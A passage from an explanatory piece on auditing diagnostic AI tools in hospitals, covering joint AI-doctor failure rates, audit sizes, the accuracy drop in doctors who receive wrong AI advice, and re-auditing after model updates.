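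The ratio is more useful as a warning against assuming independence than as a basis for the decision. For that, a hospital could set a limit on the joint failure rate, which here is 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%). Amoei and colleagues recommend a stricter limit where a mistake could cause serious harm. Those cases also need a large audit, because an outcome that affects 1% of patients will appear only about ten times in a thousand.

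A low rate before launch doesn't guarantee a low rate in use. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors who received wrong AI recommendations lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training on AI. They therefore recommend repeating the audit with doctors who are using the tool. They also recommend repeating it after each major update, because a new model can be more accurate on average and still fail on more of the cases that doctors get wrong. The hospital also has to keep collecting some diagnoses from doctors who haven't seen the AI's answer, because otherwise it can't tell which mistakes doctors would have made without the tool.
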